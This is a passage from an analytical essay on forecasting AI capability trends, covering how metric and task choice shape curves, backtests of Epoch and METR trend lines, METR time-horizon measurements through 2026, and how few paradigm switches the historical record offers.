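| Generation | Each digit correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

The chance of getting a digit right rises by 10 percentage points with each generation. The chance of getting the whole answer right stays close to zero for three generations and then rises sharply. If the generations are a year apart, the fifth reaches a whole-answer score that a line through the third and fourth would not reach for another two years, although nothing unusual happened to the model.

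When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models from the GPT-3 family partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the apparently sudden abilities on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only when the model ranked the right option first. By choosing a harsh enough metric, they could also make ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

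Jason Wei, who led the paper that popularised the idea of sudden abilities, replied that people often want an exact match. Someone who asks for a sum has no use for an answer with most of the digits right. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's training error fell below a certain level, even with metrics that gave partial credit. So harsh scoring explains many of the sudden abilities, but probably not all.

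A smooth metric can also be hard to use for forecasting. In a 2024 follow-up, Schaeffer and other colleagues found that a model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests depends on how much probability it gives to the specific wrong options as well as to the right one. This weakens the relationship between scale and accuracy, and anyone forecasting accuracy would also have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options.

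These studies compare models of different sizes or at different stages of training, so they don't directly show whether progress was smooth over time. They do help settle part of the older dispute. Yudkowsky was right that a smooth measure may underlie a sudden effect, but that measure was often available beforehand. In the digit example, a forecaster could have used the formula p¹⁰ to predict the take-off two generations early.

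### How the choice of tasks bends a curve

Even a benchmark that counts correct answers in the simplest way has a built-in scale, because its makers decided how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty. Suppose a field masters one new level every year. Two benchmarks each have 100 tasks over the same five levels, but one spreads them evenly and the other has 60 at the third level:

| Year | Tasks spread evenly | Most tasks at level 3 |
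|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% |
| 3 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 80% | 85% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Both columns show scores for the same systems. Scores on the first benchmark rise in a straight line, but on the second, the year 3 score is 55 points above a trend of 5 points a year. That jump equals 11 years of progress at the trend rate, which would be a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

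Questions about the shape of a curve are hard to answer from a typical benchmark. FrontierMath, for example, had 300 problems in its original three tiers of difficulty, so a rise of 20 percentage points means that a model solved 60 more of them. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or those 60 problems may all have required one technique that it had just learned. Someone would have to look at which problems it solved to tell. For the same reason, a score of 50% doesn't mean that AI is halfway to automating mathematics.

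Combining many benchmarks reduces the problem if their distortions are independent. They may not be, because test-makers tend to choose questions near the limit of what current models can do. Shared distortions stretch the combined scale wherever the leading models were clustered when the tests were written.

Benchmarks of this kind are still good for ranking models, recording when AI first managed a particular task, and measuring delays. If one company's model reaches 60% in March and another's reaches it the following January, the delay is ten months on any vertical scale, because relabelling the axis doesn't change when each model reached that score.

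### Listing the metrics before looking at the lines

A forecaster starts with the date of the driver switch and uses old documents, such as DARPA's 1983 plan, to list every metric already in use before then, including those that proved awkward or were later abandoned. Metrics devised after that date can go on a separate list, since their inventors may have known what shape the curve would take.

The next step is to list the defensible scales for each metric, with a reason for each that doesn't depend on how the line looks. For an error rate, those would be roughly the four in the ImageNet table. Percentage points suit only short forecasts, because a straight line on that scale eventually falls below 0%. For a quantity that can grow without limit, such as cost or speed, the obvious scales are the quantity itself and its logarithm.

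The forecaster then plots every candidate metric and reports the full range of results. For the switch to deep networks, ImageNet gives a jump of 2.9 to 5.7 years, depending on the scale. PASCAL VOC's object detection scores give a jump of 0.7 years or none at all, depending on the earlier trend. A fair report would therefore put the jump between zero and about six years, and would say that uncertainty about the earlier trend could widen that range. Someone who had seen only one of these charts would have been much too confident.

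If nearly all the metrics agree, the choice hardly matters. If they disagree, the forecaster should give most weight to those whose units mean something outside the chart, such as hours of work saved or the cost of completing a job. Unlike an extra point on a benchmark, an extra hour saved is worth about the same whether it comes early or late in the series. Meaningful units also make a forecast easier to use, because a company can't plan around a capability score of 4.4 the way it can around a cost per job.

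Such units still leave some choices open, since hours can be plotted on an ordinary or a logarithmic axis. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into further problems with revenue when they tried to agree on a bet about Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Christiano guessed that its value would start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky pointed out that competition can keep a product's earnings far below its value to users. Christiano expected Codex's usefulness to rise smoothly, but with the size of each step depending on when OpenAI chose to release a new version.

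## Testing the trend on data it was not chosen from

A trend line can fit past data and still fail the next year, even if the forecaster listed every metric in advance. A hold-out test checks for this. The forecaster fixes the metric, the systems that count, the scale and the formula on a given date, records the formula's predictions, and changes none of these when the results arrive.

If the date is in the past, the exercise is a backtest, and the person running it already knows roughly what happened. How much that matters depends mostly on whether the metric existed at the time.

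| Source of bias | Forecast written down in advance | Backtest on a metric already in use | Backtest on a metric devised later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the line to the results | Removed | Removed | Removed, unless later data also changed the early scores |
| Choosing the metric or scale for its shape | Removed | Partly removed | Remains |
| Choosing a convenient start date | Removed | Remains | Remains |
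| Publishing only the tests that went well | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs belong in the middle column because people were recording prices all along. The two best-known AI trends belong in the right-hand column for most of the years they cover. No hold-out test can include cases that never had a score, so a trend in language models can pass every test without showing how often a paradigm like expert systems fails.

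### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues backtested their capability scale by extending the frontier trend as it stood at the start of September 2024. The line slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that moved the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, and they chose the September date because it falls just before the first of those models. They call it "in some sense maximally pessimistic". A deliberately hard date makes a better test than an easy one, but the resulting error isn't typical.

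Their test also uses later data, because seventeen of the benchmarks used to estimate the scale came out after September 2024, and an older model's score can depend on how it did on them. A stricter test would remove every benchmark and model released after that date, re-estimate the scale, and then fit the trend line.

Ho and colleagues next looked for a break in the trend by fitting two straight lines with one change of slope, whose date they estimated from the data. The best fit put the break in April 2024, with the frontier rising by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 afterwards. Extended to August 2025, the earlier line is 0.45 units below the later one. On their conversion from capability to METR's time horizon, that is about a fivefold difference in the length of task a model can complete. Their forecast was only "slightly" low because a forecaster in September 2024 would already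 have had five months of data from after the break.

Adding the sparse data from before 2023 makes the forecast for the year after the record ends worse. The older models lower the slope, so the line undershoots by more.

### A detector with many false alarms

It is easy to fit a break to noisy data, so Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated models whose true progress they knew. They generated a steady rise in capability, doubled its pace at a chosen date in some runs, and added noise. They scored each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The method flagged an acceleration if the slope after the estimated break was at least twice the slope before it.

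With moderate noise, and with every model speeding up, the detection method detected a doubling within two or three months. But it also raised alarms in runs where nothing had changed, with a false-positive rate that averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record.

Suppose a real doubling sets off the alarm 90% of the time, and a forecaster starts out thinking that a doubling is as likely as not. An alarm then raises the probability to

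0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.38) ≈ 70%

It would be 87% with the lowest false-positive rate and 63% with the highest. That is a useful reason to investigate further, which is how Ho and colleagues recommend using it, but it is weak evidence by itself.

The slopes estimated from the real data differ by a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2, so they did not set off the alarm. Lowering the threshold enough to flag them would produce still more false alarms.

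The case for a real acceleration therefore rests on other evidence. Epoch AI repeated the exercise in April 2026 using many forecast dates instead of one. For its general index, it fitted each of its eight curves to the data up to June 2024, measured the errors on later models, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over six months. This procedure largely prevents the choice of a convenient start date.

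The best-performing curve, which has a separate line for reasoning models, partly relies on hindsight because there were no reasoning models in June 2024. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say precisely how fast progress had become. It also noted that the three measures that sped up focus mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning.

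The results since late 2025 are a better test, because Ho and colleagues had already published their slopes. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ten months of progress from there, to June 2026, would bring the frontier to 157 at the slope from before the break, 161 at their average slope of 0.55 units a year, and about 164 at the slope from after the break. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month. Epoch AI has changed the index's formula and added benchmarks since then, and this is a single model, but the slope from before the break looks clearly too low. So far, the frontier is about a month ahead of the three-year forecast that Ho and colleagues called naive.

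The trend may already have broken again. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled its pace since October 2025, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Outsiders can't run a hold-out test on that estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

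### Why the switch looks like a change of slope

Reasoning models did produce a jump, as well as faster progress afterwards. The table compares the frontier with a line that starts at Claude 3.5 Sonnet and rises at the old rate of 0.352 units a year:

| Model | Release | Capability | Old trend | Lead over old trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 1.81 | None |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 | 1.89 | 0.8 years |
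| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 1.98 | 0.8 years |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 2.10 | 1.2 years |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | 2.21 | 1.3 years |

The first reasoning model already had more than half of GPT-5's lead. Someone looking at this table in August 2025 could reasonably have called the switch a modest jump. The steeper slope became the larger part of the lead only later, because it kept widening the gap after the jump had added its 0.8 years. By June 2026 the frontier was about 1.9 years ahead of this line, and the jump accounted for about 40% of that lead.

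The fitting method also hides the jump. In Ho and colleagues' model of an acceleration, the two lines meet at the break, so the model can only approximate a sudden jump by starting the steeper line before the jump happens. This may be why the fitted break comes before the first reasoning model.

The jump was small because reasoning was added to large pretrained models, which kept their existing abilities, and because o1-mini was an early and small example of the method. The scale also averages over many kinds of test, including common-sense questions, on which long calculation helps little. Developers then had a new way to improve each generation of models, and they used it several times within a year.

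A driver that replaced pretraining might behave differently. It could improve unnoticed for years and then overtake the leader in one step, as aeroplanes did with the Atlantic record, or it could start worse at most things. This one switch is too little evidence to tell which is more likely.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's trend is a useful second case because it comes from a separate set of tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, describes 170 tasks in software engineering and related fields. They range from choosing the right file, which takes three seconds, to programming work that takes a day or more. Skilled people attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers used the typical time of the successful attempts as each task's length. They estimated the length of 21 others.

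Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the time a person takes, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the capability scale. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a β of 0.86, for example, a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 80% of twelve-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

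A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date. They found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. The line runs from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

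METR devised this measure near the end of the six years it covers, so those years are not a record of successful forecasts. To measure models from before 2023, its researchers had to write 66 tasks, none longer than 30 seconds. The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so they tested a substitute and plotted it at GPT-3's release date. Success rates also shift abruptly between these very short tasks and the longer ones, and joins of this kind cause problems in combined benchmarks too.

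Kwa and colleagues ran one partial hold-out test. They set the very short tasks aside, fitted a line to models from 2023 to 2025 and extended it backwards, whereas such tests usually run forwards. They judged that the line agreed with the trend since 2019, although it was about 20% steeper. This is evidence that the short tasks didn't create the trend, but it can't show that someone in 2019 would have chosen to measure progress this way.

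### What changing the tasks did

Measuring a trend over a long period requires harder tasks every year or two, and changing the tasks partly changes the metric. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised another 53. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those.

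The same models then got different results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Lower scores for old models and higher scores for new ones make a line steeper:

| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
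| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old results for models released before 2023. The difference in the middle row would matter to anyone making plans, because over three years a doubling time of 165 days multiplies the horizon by about 100, while one of 131 days multiplies it by about 330. METR attributes the change to new tasks with a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Its researchers had good reasons for each change to the tasks, such as unclear instructions or ways for models to cheat, and there is no sign that they were trying to steepen the line.

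The choice of tasks can matter even more. When Kwa and colleagues applied their formula to SWE-bench Verified, using the length estimates that came with it, the horizon doubled about every 70 days. For models from the same period, the horizon on METR's own tasks doubled every 143 days. The choice of people to time matters too, since outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff to fix problems in METR's software.

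Some of these uncertainties affect the level of the line much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but this possible bias could not be tested with the available data.

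Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equal amounts of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard tasks of each length are for AI and found almost no increase in difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Part of the steady rise between GPT-4 and early 2025 may have come from models moving through this range. That can't explain the fast growth since then, because the leading models' horizons were already longer than 30 minutes.

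### The seven-month forecast since March 2025

In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. If it doubled every seven months, the forecast for n months later is

2^(n/7) hours

Kwa and colleagues had also seen signs that the pace picked up in 2024. Ho and colleagues summarise this as a doubling time of about four months. The table extends both rates from the same starting point. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each have two results because METR tested them on both sets of tasks.

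| Date and model | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, GPT-5 | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.3 hours, later 3.6 |
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours, later 5.3 |
| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.0 hours | 6.7 hours | About 12 hours |
| November 2026, best public models | 7.2 hours | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours |

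The seven-month forecast was too low every time. By November 2026 it was too low by a factor of 3.7, and it doesn't reach 27 hours until December 2027, 13 months late. Uncertainty about the fitted slope doesn't explain the miss, since even the shortest doubling time in the 95% interval gives only about 13 hours for that month.

The four-month rate did much better, even though it came from a short and noisy stretch of data. A forecaster who gave more weight to the long, straight record would have picked the worse trend line.

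It is hard to say how much better, because the last two rows aren't comparable. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its January 2026 tasks, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. For November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the 27-hour figure comes from new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Joining the two results would imply a doubling time of almost eight months since February, whereas Kinniment and colleagues put it at 3.6 months.

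The miss is probably too large for the new tasks alone to explain. If the human times for the new tasks were too long by a factor of 2.3, the largest systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, the true figure would be about 12 hours, still 1.6 times the forecast. The seven-month line was also already falling below the measured results in 2025, on the original tasks.

This evidence covers only work that a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

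### Forecasts that people wrote down first

The table above is still partly a backtest, because its two doubling times were chosen after the results were known. Published forecasts that gave a number and a date are a better test.

The best documented example is a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. On 14 January 2026, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, she predicted the longest it would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She forecast slightly above the older trend because recent growth might be faster.

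Seven weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. She no longer found 24 hours plausible and guessed that the true figure for this kind of task would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

With a month of the year left, her January forecast looks rather good. The highest published result, 27 hours, is 12% above her median and well inside her range, while the March guess is nearly four times too high. But METR measured the 27 hours on harder tasks than the ones she had in mind, and the result on the old tasks might well have been over 100 hours. Her forecast named the measure but didn't say what should happen if METR replaced the tasks, so judging it by either set is defensible.

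Other forecasts from 2025 were too high:

- The authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August. A comment in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, puts the best score that month at about 75%, up from roughly 64% when the scenario came out. Progress was real but about half as fast as they had predicted.
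- ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours. Progress that year was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jump.

Progress in 2025 was faster than the old trend, but the people who expected a dramatic break from it were too early. Any set of forecasts like this has a selection bias, because people write about the ones that are bold or that miss in an interesting way. A fair score would need a list of every forecast on a given question, including the dull ones.

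A larger forecast by Kwa and colleagues is still open. They extended their trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and expected AI to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 27 hours in November 2026, it would reach 167 hours around September 2027, before that range begins. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there around June 2028.

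A forecaster who wants to avoid these arguments should write down the predicted number, the task set it applies to, and a rule for replacing that task set. The simplest rule is to run the last few models on both the old and the new tasks, and to restate the forecast in the new units before seeing any later results.

### What a handful of switches can establish

Suppose every driver switch has the same chance p of breaking a trend, and that the switches are independent. The chance that n switches in a row leave it intact is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n did, the highest p that the record doesn't rule out at the 95% level is

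1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three. It works well for large n and badly for small n:

| Switches without a break | Rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% | 95% |
| 2 | 150% | 78% |
| 4 | 75% | 53% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |

Since hand-written rules, AI has switched to statistical learning, then deep networks, then large-scale pretraining, then reasoning. Even if the trend had survived all four switches, the chance of a break at the next one could be as high as 53%. That figure is an upper bound at 95% confidence, not an estimate, and someone with good independent reasons to expect continuity could reasonably settle on a much lower one. Getting the bound below 10% from the record alone would take 29 switches without a break.

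The bound also assumes that the switches are independent, but pretraining and reasoning both build on deep networks, often in the same companies and with the same rapidly growing supply of computing power. The last three switches may therefore count as fewer than three independent cases. If the whole record contains only two, the bound rises to 78%. The formula also assumes that a failed switch would have been counted, but if AI had stalled for good in the 1990s, few people would be drawing these charts and the failure would probably be missing from the record.

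A more basic problem is that the record is imperfect. Nobody measured general capability across the first two switches, and ImageNet scores jumped by three to six years' worth of progress when deep networks arrived. The switch to reasoning models has by far the best data, and the frontier kept rising through it, but at roughly twice the earlier rate.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the forecaster needs. The old trend succeeded for someone who only wants to know whether AI will keep improving, but failed for someone who needs to know when a model will be able to do a week's work unaided. One failure in four raises the upper bound on the failure rate to 75%, and the lower bound is about 1%, so the count is almost no help in predicting what will happen at the next switch. The failure does refute the stronger claim that a change of driver leaves the slope unchanged, because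 a single good counterexample is enough.
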